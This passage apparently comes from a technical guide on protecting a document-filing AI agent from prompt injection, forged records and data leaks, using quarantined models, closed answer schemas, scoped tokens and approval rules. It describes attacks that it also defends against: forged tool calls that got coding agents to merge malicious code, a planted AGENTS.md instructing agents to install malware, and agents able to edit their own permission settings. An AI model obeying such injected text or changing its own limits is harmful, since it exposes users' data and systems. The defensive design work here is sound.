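Suppose the agent has to add up a month's payments. It goes through everything that resembles a payment and adds the amounts, rather than looking up one named field of one named record. The task never requires checking the suffix on a field name, so the model includes the fake payment even though that payment's field names lack the correct suffix. To change the owner of a particular file, an attacker would need the model to accept an "owner" field with the wrong suffix, which it rarely did.

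Many filing tasks are vulnerable in this way, including counting a supplier's invoices and forwarding everything in a list. The designer can avoid the problem by having the controller count, add and select. When the agent asks how many invoices a supplier has sent, the controller calculates the answer from its database, which doesn't contain the fake item, and returns "14".

### Consequences for the design

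An attacker can forge an entry only by getting characters they choose into the model's context. If the context contains only numbers, times, identifiers and words from the company's own lists, the attacker has nowhere to put a forged entry. This is a better guarantee than any rate in the tables because it doesn't depend on how well a particular model reads JSON. It is also the strongest argument for leaving free text out of a metadata listing.

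Admitting one free-text field removes the guarantee for every other field. For example, a file name can imitate a record with any owner, arrival time or hash, so if the agent sees file names, even the receiver-recorded fields in the listing become unreliable. A misleading name can therefore do more harm than a designer might expect. The controller still stores the correct values, but the model may not use them.

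The same condition applies to the rest of the context. In one attack by Choi and colleagues, the description of a proposed code change contained a complete fake tool call, with a result that showed a harmless change. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI took it as a record that they had already inspected the code, and moved to merge the real, malicious change. An email subject line could similarly imitate the result of a file search, so a clean file listing doesn't protect an agent that reads strangers' subject lines in the same conversation.

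Some tasks do need a text field, such as the captions in a photo archive. For these, random identifiers are a simple second defence. The controller can replace a predictable identifier like file-0612 with a random one for each session and translate it back when the agent calls a tool. Uploaders must never see the random identifiers, because an attacker who knows the one for their own file can include it in a caption. The "Buy Now" attack failed against OpenAI's Atlas browser because Atlas gives the elements on a page random identifiers.

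Any rule about who sent or owns a file belongs in the controller's code. In the earlier example of the fake Harlow Paper invoice, when the agent tries to email file-0612 to accounting, the controller looks up the owner in its own database, finds "unknown outsider", and refuses. The model's belief about the owner can't affect this decision because the controller doesn't use it.

In *SPILLWAY* (2026), code checks the target of an action, such as an email's recipient address. If the target came from a tool result and not from the user's task, it normally has to appear in a field that a trusted tool uses for identities, and must not also appear in free text. An address that appears only in the body of a message therefore fails. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, keeps the records of which changes are approved in a fixed program outside the model. *NetInjectBench*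 also notes that the program can approve the wrong action if those records are wrong, out of date or under an attacker's control.

The controller can only check conditions that someone has written as rules. A rule such as "Only approved suppliers' invoices go to accounting" is easy to write for an agent with one job. A general assistant handles requests that nobody foresaw, and strict CaMeL's low utility shows how much less useful such an agent can become when the rules have to cover everything. A filing agent with a few fixed actions should be much easier to secure.

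Asking the user for approval helps less than it seems to if the model writes the request. In the test with the forged maintainer, Claude Code asked for permission to install a package "as suggested by maintainer". Claude in Chrome asked to click without specifying what it would click on. An approval message should instead show facts the controller looked up itself, such as the file's real name and the account that uploaded it.

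### Newer models, independent tests and fixes

The six models in the study date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. Training against ordinary injections probably isn't enough. Edelman and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to resist text that sounds like a user, and it became very good at this, but imitations of its own message markers still fooled it. Training on fake markers didn't help against text that only sounded like a user.

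Choi and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how the agent formats its data. This is realistic for public tools, whose code or output anyone can inspect. When a format exists only on an AI company's servers, the attacker has to trick the model into revealing it. Choi told The Hacker News (*New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick*, 2026) that his team did this for GPT, Claude and Gemini, with varying effort. A company's larger and smaller models tend to share a format, so an attacker can start with the smaller one, which is easier to trick.

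Keeping the metadata format private gives little protection. A private filing agent is harder to attack because outsiders have no copy to study, but many companies will build theirs on a public cloud storage connector, whose format is public too. Even a custom listing is likely to have fields called "name" and "owner", and the tests with dollar signs suggest that a good guess at the format may be enough.

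The closest independent test, *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon, 2026), covers false claims rather than forged records. The researchers planted statements that contradicted the source the user had told the agent to rely on. In one case, a buyer's evidence claimed an authorised refund of $1,074.99, while the shop's order record said $899.99. Across five models and 90 such cases, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence.

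Progent barely changed this rate, at 15.4%, although it had more than halved the success of forged fields in the other study. The harmful calls used tools that the task required, and the correct values weren't known until the agent looked them up, so the rules rarely provided a basis for blocking the calls. CaMeL again stopped nearly all attacks (1.3% succeeded) and again made the agent much less useful, since it completed 13.3% of legitimate tasks. A defence that removes suspicious text cut the success of planted goals to 2.4%, but false claims about the current situation still worked 12.1% of the time. The paper concludes that a program should accept each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. For the filing agent, that source is again the controller's own records.

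No general fix was publicly available by July 2026. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed that agent data injection works, but Choi's team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned". There was also no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

Developers who can inspect a model's internal activity can also check whether the model is treating each piece of text as a tool result. Edelman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to do this. If part of a tool result registers as something else, the program can flag it. The classifier separated attacks from clean conversations almost perfectly, but it only detects text that imitates a different participant in the conversation. It would probably miss a fake file inside a listing, which still looks like a tool result.

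## Extracting facts from contents without showing them to the acting model

Some model has to read the files to separate invoices from the rest. A quarantined model, which has no tools, can do this, but the designer has to control what it can pass back to the acting model, because anything it writes may come from the attacker.

### Five designs for a file-sorting assistant

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare five designs for an assistant that finds and sorts files on a user's computer. An attacker controls the names and contents of some files and wants the assistant to run harmful commands or leak data.

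| Design | How it works | What it stops | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open shell | The model reads files and can run any command | Nothing | One file can make the model run the attacker's code |
| User confirmation | The user approves each command | Attacks that the user recognises | Harmful commands that look innocent |
| Action-selector | The model picks from ready-made commands and never sees the results | All injections in files | Nothing from the files, but the assistant can hardly search by meaning |
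| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of commands before it reads anything | Commands outside the plan | Misuse of the commands in the plan |
| Isolated models | A separate model reads each file and returns a closed value | Any effect of one file on another | A wrong label on the malicious file itself |

In plan-then-execute, the plan has to fix where files may go as well as which commands may run. Sorting takes little more than a "find" and a "move" command, but even a plan limited to those two is unsafe if the model fills in their arguments after reading a file. Instructions in the file can lead the model to find confidential documents and move them to a public network drive.

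With isolated models, the assistant can still search by meaning if the task, such as sorting invoices, can be split into a separate question about each file.

### One quarantined model per file

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the isolated design map-reduce, after a method for processing large data sets. The "map" step handles each item separately, and the "reduce" step combines the results. For the shared folder, the controller could run this program:

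```
for file in new_files:
    model  = start_quarantined_model()      # empty context, no tools
    answer = model.ask("Which category fits?", text_of(file), CATEGORIES)
    label[file.id] = answer if answer in CATEGORIES else "unreadable"
```

for id in label:
    move(id, FOLDER_FOR[label[id]])
    if label[id] == "invoice":
        email(ACCOUNTING, attachment=id)
```

Each model starts with an empty context, so an injection in file 12 can't affect the label of file 300. If the developer saves money by giving one model 50 files at a time, a single malicious file could change the labels of the other 49.

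In this version, the reduce step is ordinary code, but the acting model can take its place, receiving the list of labels and deciding what to do with them. Using the model helps when a user asks for something the developer didn't foresee, such as moving only the contracts that arrived this week. It is safe only if the labels are closed values.

### Keeping the answers closed

A prompt that asks for a one-word answer is not enough, since a malicious file can persuade the quarantined model to write something longer. The program has to enforce the limit, starting with a schema that lists the permitted fields and their types. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, allow only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true or false, and choices from a fixed list. A schema for invoices might look like this:

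```
category:      one of CATEGORIES
supplier:      position in the company's supplier list, or 0 for "unknown"
order_number:  whole number from 0 to 999999
amount_cents:  whole number from 0 to 100000000
(no other fields)
```

Constrained decoding makes the model follow the schema. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and picks one. Before it picks, the software that runs the model can remove every token that could not lead to a valid answer. If the model has written "inv" and the only category starting that way is "invoice", it has to finish that word. The attacker can still influence which category the model picks, but can't get a sentence into the answer. Several model providers offer constrained decoding as "structured outputs", which Jacob and colleagues use.

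The controller should check the answer again in its own code, because a reply may break off halfway and a provider may not enforce every limit in the schema, such as the range of a number. It should also check field names, because a model that can invent field names can put a sentence in one.

A whole number of unlimited length can encode an instruction, with two digits for each letter. The acting model is unlikely to decode it, but the range can still be limited, since no invoice needs a 200-digit amount. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent this kind of encoding, but they treat any whole number as safe because, in their view, a number can't contain an instruction.

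If an answer fails any check, the controller should reject all of it and record "unreadable". Repairing or quoting it is risky. Suppose the answer is "invoice" followed by a request to forward the contracts. Keeping only the first word would hide a sign of an attack, and sending the acting model an error message that quotes the answer would deliver the injection. The controller can safely retry once with a fresh quarantined model, and if that also fails, an employee can look at the file.

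Jacob and colleagues tested closed values on three agents. A shopping agent received two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for the review's relevance. A scheduling agent received meeting times from a fixed set of slots. A bug-fixing agent received a bug type from a list, plus the file and line numbers where the bug might be.

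| Agent | Model | Utility without defence | Utility with closed values | Attack success without defence | Attack success with closed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Shopping and scheduling lost nothing because the facts they needed fit into a few numbers and choices. Bug reports explain problems in prose, and much of that explanation was lost. Sorting invoices is much closer to scheduling than to bug fixing. The zeros in the last column should hold against stronger injections too, because the design passes no text to the acting model. Finding a good schema can take work, however, and the one for bug fixing needed considerable testing on a separate set of bugs.

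### What a "reason" field lets back in

Developers often add a short text field to a schema, such as "reason" or "summary", to see why a model chose a label. Constrained decoding doesn't keep an attacker's text out of this field, because any sentence is a valid value. The attacker only has to get the quarantined model to copy a sentence into it.

In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and risks of such a field. Their Explore Agent reads untrusted text and sends short hints to a Safe Agent, which has the tools. They capped each hint at 100 characters in the bug-fixing tests because they reasoned that attacks on the strongest models tend to need long injections. A separate detector also screened the hints.

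With GPT-5.2, the pair fixed 62.5% of bugs, about as many as an undefended agent (61.2%). When no information could cross to the agent with the tools, that agent fixed none. The benchmark's ordinary injections all failed, compared with a 97.0% success rate against the undefended agent.

The researchers then attacked their own design. They used a program to refine malicious hints against the Safe Agent, and added an instruction to the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy out one of these hints. In a separate test of this step, the Explore Agent obeyed every time. In the full run, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent eventually did what the attacker wanted in 11 of the 232 (4.7%). The researchers reran each of the 11 attacks five times and none worked again, which suggests they had succeeded by chance.

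An outsider who can upload 20 files to the shared folder, each with an independent 4.7% chance of success, has a 62% chance that at least one works. In tests with limits between 50 and 200 characters, longer hints also made attacks more successful. A hint may be worth the risk for fixing bugs, but a filing agent gains almost nothing from it.

In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), a trusted program stores each invoice and gives the agent a reference with a short summary, such as the vendor, amount and due date. Ordinary code writes the summary and replaces email addresses, account numbers and links with tokens, but a text field can still hold 512 characters of the sender's words. The filing agent could instead get the same three facts as a supplier number, an amount and a date. A second trusted program carries out only the exact actions that the company's policy has approved. Using GPT-4o-mini,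 the full system reduced attack success on the AgentDojo benchmark from 31.48% to 0.64%, while utility fell from 70.10% to 60.82%.

If employees want to see reasons, the controller can store the text and show it only to them. If the acting model needs reasons, the schema can include true-or-false fields such as "has an invoice number" and "mentions a court".

### Passing on text without reading it

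Some tasks do need prose from the file, such as a contract summary, which the controller can hold for the acting model by reference. Willison proposed this arrangement, known as the dual-model pattern, in 2023. If the user asks for the summary by email, the acting model makes two calls:

```
# written by the acting model
ask_quarantined("Summarise this contract", "file-0412")   # returns "summary-0412"
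email(to="user", body="summary-0412")

# done by the controller for the second call
check_allowed("email", recipient="user")
send(ADDRESS_OF["user"], stored_text["summary-0412"])
```

The controller replaces the reference with the real text at the last moment, outside any model. No model with tools reads the summary, but the summary can still be false or contain a harmful link. It can also leak data if the quarantined model saw anything private. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a drafted email could hide secrets in invisible characters. The quarantined model should therefore receive only the file it has to summarise.

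Text kept from one agent's acting model becomes dangerous again if another agent reads it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each of which kept untrusted text away from its own acting model. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. The main agent got the data from a database agent, had it summarised without reading it, and included the summary in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so it also followed an injection from the database and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

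Their fix is to send the request and the untrusted data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's acting model gets only a reference to the data. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% when each agent was protected separately, and 0.0% with separate channels. The gap between the last two figures is small, but a company that adds an email agent to its filing agent can close it with little effort by sending summaries as attachments that the email agent can't open.

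### Writing the program before opening any file

In the map-reduce example, a developer wrote the program for a known job. A general assistant gets requests that nobody prepared for, so in the code-then-execute pattern the acting model writes a program for each request. It does this before any untrusted data arrives. The best-known version is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. If the user asks the agent to sort the folder and send invoices to accounting, the acting model might write:

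```
for f in list_files("shared"):
    category = quarantined("Which category?", f, CATEGORIES)
    if category == "invoice":
        email(to=ACCOUNTING, attachment=f)
    move(f, FOLDER_FOR[category])
```

The controller runs this program, and the acting model doesn't even see the labels. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs but can't add a new one. For example, a malicious file could cause the program to email that file to accounting, but not to email a contract to a stranger.

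The plan alone doesn't control the data that goes into each step. Suppose the program looks up a recipient's address in a document and emails them a report. An attacker who changes the address receives the report, even though every step was part of the plan. CaMeL tracks where each value came from, so a rule can block any email whose address came from an untrusted file.

These rules make the agent less useful. When Hu and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut attack success from 41.5% to 0% but completed only 30.9% of legitimate tasks, compared with 61.9% for an undefended agent. To save money, they allowed the acting model three attempts at each program instead of ten. The original CaMeL paper reported about 35% for this model with ten attempts, so the lower limit explains little of the loss.

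*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) attributes much of the loss to the policies. CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks (37.5%) with each of the study's two models when its policy checks were on, because the rules made many tasks impossible. The paper's own agent, Randori, completed roughly twice as many under rules that are always on. But some tasks, including those that ask an agent to read a file and act on what it finds, are still impossible under such rules unless someone explicitly approves the untrusted data.

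### FIDES and questions asked along the way

A program written in advance can't adapt to unexpected results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, which lets the acting model plan one step at a time. FIDES labels every value as trusted or untrusted, shows the model the trusted values, and replaces each untrusted one with a reference. If FIDES were applied to the shared folder, the model could read the sizes and times in the metadata listing but not the file names.

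When the acting model needs a fact from hidden text, it can ask a quarantined model a question and specify the type of answer. For example, it can require a true-or-false answer when checking whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES records the type along with the label, so a policy can let the agent act on an untrusted yes-or-no answer but not on an untrusted sentence.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows utility when there was no attack.

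| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted values clearly helped in three of the four areas, because an ordinary agent that read one untrusted email was then allowed to do little else. In travel, the agent was still allowed to use many tools after reading untrusted data, so FIDES only added complexity. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, made better use of the references and raised the travel result from 41% to 68%.

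With policy checks on, no attack succeeded, after the researchers manually removed three that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes. Without the checks, 21 attacks succeeded, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent. Those 21 were possible because FIDES also has a tool that reveals hidden text, and the acting model was free to use it.

These tests don't measure how well closed answers work, because the researchers tested a version without constrained decoding. They considered it unnecessary for most of the benchmark's tasks, and their classification supports this. The agent's next step depended on untrusted contents in 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but 43.8% of banking tasks and 42.9% of Slack tasks. The agent could do the other tasks by passing references along, sometimes with help from a quarantined model.

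In one banking task, the user wanted the password changed if there had been a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates of transactions but not their descriptions. It decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success, but the agent was guessing from metadata when it could have asked about the description.

Planning step by step also uses more tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied both approaches to agents that operate a computer screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the tokens that an undefended agent uses. The FIDES version added 29.6 times as many, because it sent the whole history to the planning model at every step. For a job that repeats every day, such as sorting the folder, a fixed program uses fewer tokens and is easier to check.

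### Screening résumés

Ranking applicants is harder than sorting files because each résumé's score affects the other applicants' places. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues begin with a model that reads all the résumés in one prompt. An applicant can then include instructions in a résumé that tell the model to rank that applicant first, or to ignore anyone who worked for a certain company.

A search program can instead pick the résumés most similar to the job requirements, so an applicant can't discredit a rival. This protection ends if a model then reads the top results to summarise them.

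With map-reduce, the acting model turns the job requirements into criteria, such as years of experience and highest degree. A separate quarantined model fills in these criteria for each résumé, and ordinary code ranks the résumés. This method handles more complex criteria than a similarity search can.

For the summary, the acting model can write a template before anyone opens a résumé, such as "[first candidate] has [number] more years of experience than [second candidate]." Quarantined models extract each candidate's years of experience, and a program calculates the difference. The controller can fill in the names when it displays the result to the recruiter. The text is as safe as the template, but good templates take effort to write, and they leave out any unusual strength that nobody thought to ask about.

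Invented experience still gets through, since a false number of years is in the right format and passes every check.

### When the label is false

Jacob and colleagues say that their method does not prevent deception, and the same is true of every design here. A convincing fake invoice still gets the label "invoice" and goes to accounting. The file alone can't show whether the company owes the money, so that has to be checked against records the outsider didn't write.

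A company that issues purchase orders already has such records. The quarantined model extracts the order number and the amount, and the controller compares them with the order:

```
order = orders.find(order_number)
match = (order exists
         and order.supplier == supplier_of(upload_account)
         and order.goods_received
         and amount_cents <= order.unpaid_cents)
route(file, "accounting" if match else "manual review")
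```

If the invoice passes, accounting should still pay the bank account in the supplier's existing record, not the one printed on the invoice. A criminal who takes over a supplier's upload account and copies a real order number could then at most cause a payment to the real supplier. Before changing a supplier's bank details, the company needs to call the supplier at a number it already has on file. Some bills, such as those for electricity or legal advice, have no purchase order, so a person will always need to handle them.

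The designer can also limit how much a single file can affect the result. In the shopping agent, the acting model received the median of the review scores, which one extreme review can hardly move. If five reviews score a product 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, a fake 10 raises the average from 3.8 to 4.8 but leaves the median at 4. An attacker who posts dozens of reviews can still shift the median. In the folder, a file's label should decide only where that file goes, and should never cause the agent to delete or replace another file. The controller can also cap the number of invoices it forwards from any one account in a day.

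Asking a second model to confirm the label probably adds little. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* tested two models that checked each other's view of a web page, one using a screenshot and the other using the page's code. The models struggled to tell fabricated cookie banners from real ones without interfering with ordinary tasks. A well-made fake invoice poses a similar problem, because both models would see the same convincing document.

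A person can check a doubtful value faster if the program shows where it came from. The quarantined model can return a page and line number for the amount, and the controller can copy that passage from the file and display it next to the purchase order. The model should not write out the quotation itself, because a malicious file could make it quote something that isn't there. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that such references take time to check and may be unreliable. The references also don't show what the model left out, so an employee who sees only the line with the total may miss a sentence further down about a new bank account.

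A false label can also hide a document. If someone writes a legal notice to look like an advertisement, the model may label it "other", and the deadline may pass before anyone opens it. Purchase orders don't help detect this. The company can have an employee check the "other" folder every week, starting with files from unfamiliar accounts, and should not let the agent delete anything in it.

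## Enforcing the limit and testing that it holds

A quarantined model gives no protection if the acting model can open the same files. Developers often try to prevent this with a line in the agent's instructions, such as "do not open attachments", but the model may not comply. It may open an attachment because the user's task seems to require it, or because a stranger's text persuades it to. Some software also puts file contents into the context before the model has made any choice.

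UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of lecture slides on agent security, objects that relying on instructions to the model "asks the attacked component to police itself". A better test of a limit is whether the file's contents would stay out of the context even if the model did everything it could to read them. Passing that test requires permissions enforced by a program outside the model. An instruction not to read the contents is still worth keeping, because it saves the model from wasting steps on calls that will fail.

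### What metadata permissions return

An agent reaches a mailbox or an online drive with an access token, a key that the service checks on every request. Each token has one or more scopes, which define what its holder may do. The service enforces these scopes itself, so the model can't get past them, whatever it outputs.

Several services have metadata-only scopes. Gmail's is gmail.metadata, which Google describes as giving access to labels and headers but not the email body. Google's *Format* adds that a program with this scope can't request a message in either of the two formats that include the body. Such a request produces the error "Metadata scope doesn't allow format FULL", which Oleg Disrupt (2021) posted in *GetMessage issue using gmail api*. According to Google's *Method*, the scope also rules out Gmail's search parameter, so the agent has to select messages by label or go through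 the list.

Google's *DriveScopes* has one scope for seeing information about Drive files and another for seeing and downloading the files. Microsoft offers Mail.ReadBasic and Calendars.ReadBasic in Microsoft Graph, its programming interface to Outlook and other services.

| Permission | Returns | Withholds | Strangers' text that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail: gmail.metadata | Message identifier, labels, headers | Body, search | Subject, sender's display name and address |
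| Drive: drive.metadata.readonly | Information about files, such as name, size and type | Downloads | File name, description, custom properties, camera and lens names |
| Graph: Mail.ReadBasic | Most message properties | Body, body preview, attachments, extended properties | Subject, sender's display name and address |
| Graph: Calendars.ReadBasic | Most event properties | Body, attachments, extensions | Event title, location |
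| Free/busy lookup | Times when a person is occupied | Most or all details of the events | Usually none |

Every permission in the table except the last lets the agent read text that an outsider can write, so the attacks on Gemini through subject lines and invitations would still reach an agent limited to those permissions. Free/busy lookups are the safest choice for a scheduling agent. Some calendar services add titles and locations for callers with wider rights, so the controller should copy only the times.

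The uploader can set many of the fields in a file's Drive metadata. Among them, Google's *REST Resource* lists a description and arbitrary name-value pairs that every app can see. The creation and modification times are also writable, so neither reliably shows when a file arrived. Drive detects a file's type only if the uploading program doesn't declare one. Only Google can set the size and the MD5 hash.

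Google's ranking of Gmail scopes is a poor guide to the risk from injections. It places gmail.metadata in the most restricted class, along with full access to the mailbox, and permission to send email one class lower. This order makes sense for privacy, since headers show who writes to whom, but for an agent that reads strangers' text, permission to send is often more dangerous than access to metadata.

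Metadata scopes also aren't enough when the agent has to change something. A program that archives or relabels Gmail messages needs gmail.modify, which also lets it read and send email. Moving messages in Outlook requires Mail.ReadWrite, which also grants access to their bodies. Drive, however, has a scope for managing metadata, and a file's parent folder is a metadata field, so that scope may be enough to move files without reading them.

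The controller should therefore hold the tokens, and the acting model should get only narrow tools. One small program with a metadata token produces the listing. Another, with a broader token, accepts a message identifier and one of the company's labels, and does nothing else. The listing program should have only the metadata token, because with the broader one a mistake in its code could expose everything. Google explains that in Drive, for example, the same method returns a file's metadata or, with one extra parameter, its contents. If the listing program passes on parameters that the model wrote, only the token's scope prevents a download.

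The designer should confirm all this with the agent's real token. In *count unread emails with mailreadbasic permission*, a developer tried a query that Microsoft's testing tool listed as needing only Mail.ReadBasic, and got the message bodies back. Most likely the tool was signed in with broader permissions, but the thread doesn't establish the cause. Documentation can also change. Khalili (2021), in *Count unread emails with mail.readbasic permission?*, quotes a description that says the permission doesn't cover searching messages, but the current description doesn't mention search.

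### Local files: a fixed record or a shell

Files on a company's own server have no scopes, so the tools and the operating system have to set the limit. The safest tool returns a fixed record:

```
def describe(file_id):
    row = database.find(file_id)      # fails for unknown identifiers
    return {
        "id":       row.id,
        "size":     row.size_bytes,
        "type":     row.type if row.type in TYPES else "other",
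        "arrived":  row.arrival_time,
        "uploader": row.contact_number or 0,      # 0 means "unknown"
        "category": row.category if row.category in CATEGORIES
                    else "unreadable",
    }
```

The controller fills in the database when a file arrives, so this function never accesses the file. The model supplies an identifier instead of a path, so it cannot point the function at anything else.

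Blocking the commands that print files, as developers sometimes do, doesn't stop an agent from reading those files if it has a shell, which runs any command the model types. Dozens of ordinary programs can print a file's text, including those that sort lines, compare two files or search for a word. Even the standard command for identifying a file's type prints the title and author of some older Office documents.

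If the agent must have a shell, Unix file permissions can enforce part of the limit. An account that may list a folder but not read its files can see their names, sizes and times but can't open them. With write permission on the folders, the account can also move the files. It can delete them too, so the company needs a backup that the account can't reach. A different account has to own the files, because an owner can restore its own read permission. The file names remain visible, which is another reason to store each upload under an internal identifier.

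The agent must also be unable to change the rules. Kunkel and Doosthosseini point out that general-purpose agents such as OpenCode keep their tools and permissions in editable settings, so an agent that can write to those settings may alter its own limits. The settings should belong to an account that the agent can't use.

### How contents return by another route

Even with a narrow tool, pieces of a file can reach the acting model through features that nobody thinks of as reading.

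| Route | What can come back | What the controller should do |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | A passage around the matching words | Return identifiers only |
| Thumbnails | A readable picture of the first page | Remove image links, and send the model no images |
| Error messages | Fragments of the file that caused the error | Replace the message with a fixed code |
| Archive listings | Names that the sender gave the files inside | Return the number of files and their types |
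| Links and shortcuts | The contents of a different file | Refuse links, or check the target |
| Instruction files | The whole text, before the task begins | Start the agent in a folder that outsiders can't write to |

Gmail's search results and message records can easily expose body text to an agent that is supposed to see only metadata. A message record can include a snippet, which Google's *gmail v1.users.messages* defines as "a short part of the message text". The sample program in Google's *List Gmail messages* prints this snippet after the word "Subject". A developer who copied the sample would give the agent text from the body, and a reviewer reading the output would probably mistake it for a header.

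Search can mislead the agent even when it returns no text. A program that uploads a file to Drive can supply up to 128 KB of text for the search index. Drive never returns this text in a metadata record, but the file may match searches for words it doesn't contain. An attacker could use this to make a fake invoice appear in searches for a real supplier.

Google's *Manage file metadata* explains that thumbnails are part of Drive's metadata. Each file's record contains a short-lived link to the thumbnail, and a model that accepts images can read an invoice from it. The record also has fields for links that open or download the file. If the file is public and the agent has a separate tool for loading web pages, these links may give the agent the full contents, so the controller should drop every link from the listing.

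A symbolic link is a file-system entry that points to another path. It can have a harmless name such as "notes.txt" and lead to a file of passwords elsewhere on the machine. In 2026, security researchers found that six popular coding agents would follow such a link out of the project folder and change the file it led to. The approval request sometimes showed only the harmless name, so the user unknowingly approved a change to a different file. Several vendors have since fixed the problem.

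An archive in the shared folder could contain a symbolic link. If the unpacking program keeps the link, a text extractor may later follow it and process one of the company's own files. The controller should refuse links while unpacking. Where it has to allow them, it should open the file and then check which file it has opened, because an attacker might switch the target before the file is opened if the check came first. Drive shortcuts need a similar check, since a shortcut has its own name but contains the identifier of a different file.

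Instruction files are the hardest route to notice because they load without a tool call. Many coding agents look for an AGENTS.md file in the folder where they start and add its text to the model's instructions. In October 2026, TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reported that the security company Forever Security had found a malicious AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like engineering notes and contained instructions for the agent to install malware and steal session tokens. The company says it stopped the attack before any serious damage and reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code.

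Forever Security couldn't determine how the file got there, but it suspects a browser saved it from a compromised website, since some sites can start a download without a click. The account is Forever Security's own and gives no success rate. Still, the weakness applies to the shared folder, where an outsider can upload a file with any name. If the agent starts in a copy of that folder synchronised to a disk, it may load the outsider's text before anyone gives it a task. The agent should start in an empty folder of its own, with automatic loading turned off.

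### When somebody needs the contents

Some files will need a closer look, such as a letter that fits none of the categories. Without a procedure for this, employees will work around the limit, perhaps by pasting the letter into the agent's chat. A workable procedure has five steps.

1. An employee who already has the right to read the file asks to open it. The acting model can flag a file with a fixed code such as "needs review", but can't request the contents. Otherwise, an attacker could get a file opened just by making it hard to classify.
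2. The controller starts a fresh session with an empty context and gives it that one file. The session has no tools that send, delete, move or load anything from the web, and no memory that a later session will read.
3. The employee asks questions about the file. The controller displays the answers as plain text, without working links or images.
4. The employee chooses what goes back to the acting model from a fixed list, such as a category or "no action needed". None of the conversation goes back.
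5. The controller deletes the session and records the exception.

If the employee wants to answer the letter, they can ask the session for a draft, check it and send it from their own email program. This takes an extra minute, but the session that read the stranger's letter can never send anything.

The record should include who asked, when, the file's identifier and hash, a reason from a fixed list, and the value returned. These details show whether exceptions are becoming routine. If employees open 40 letters a month for the same reason, the company probably needs a new category. The transcript should be stored separately from the logs because it contains the stranger's text, and somebody may later ask an agent to review the logs.

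### The Agents Rule of Two

This procedure follows a rule that Meta published in October 2025 under the name "Agents Rule of Two". The rule names three properties:

- The agent processes input from people it has no reason to trust.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If a task needs all three and can't continue in a new session, a person has to approve the agent's actions or another reliable check has to validate them.

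The rule is close to Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property also includes making changes, so it covers an agent that misfiles a legal notice or pays the wrong supplier.

| Session | Untrusted input | Private data or sensitive systems | Changes or communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting model that receives only closed values | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quarantined model that classifies one file | Yes | No, apart from the file itself | No |
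| Exception session for a confidential letter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Acting model that also sees file names | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "no" in the first row is open to interpretation, because a category still depends on what the stranger wrote and a strict reader could count it as untrusted input. Accepting it is reasonable because a category can't hold an instruction, but the controller must still check that the action makes sense. The last row breaks the rule, although it differs from the first by only one text field.

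A fresh session is necessary because a malicious letter's text stays in the context of the model that read it. The rule also fails if sessions share a memory, because an exception session could save a note that the acting model later reads. The two sessions together would then have all three properties.

Two properties can also be enough to cause harm. An agent that has no private data but reads strangers' text and can delete files may delete the wrong ones. The rule is therefore a minimum, and the company still has to limit what each tool can do.

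### Why frequent approval prompts are weak

Asking a person to approve each action formally satisfies the rule, but it works only if the person reads every request. If the filing agent asks before each of 1,000 moves and the employee spends five seconds on each, the job takes 83 minutes. Most people would start approving requests without reading them long before the end, and an attacker needs only one careless click. UT Austin's slides give an example in which the approval prompt displays the attacker's full command, which helps only "if you actually read it".

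The slides recommend deciding in advance which actions must never become routine. Uploads and other actions that send data outside the company top the list, because a company can restore a changed file from a backup but can't take back a disclosure. The filing agent can move files between the company's own folders without approval, as long as the controller can reverse the moves. It can also email an invoice to accounting's fixed address without approval if the invoice passes the controller's checks. An email to any other address should always require approval. The employee would then see a few requests a month and have a reason to look at each one.

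### Searching the model's input for marker strings

Testing starts with the design's intended guarantee that no text from a stranger's file enters the acting model's context. A tester can check this by planting a different random string in every place that can hold text.

| Item | Places for a marker |
|---|---|
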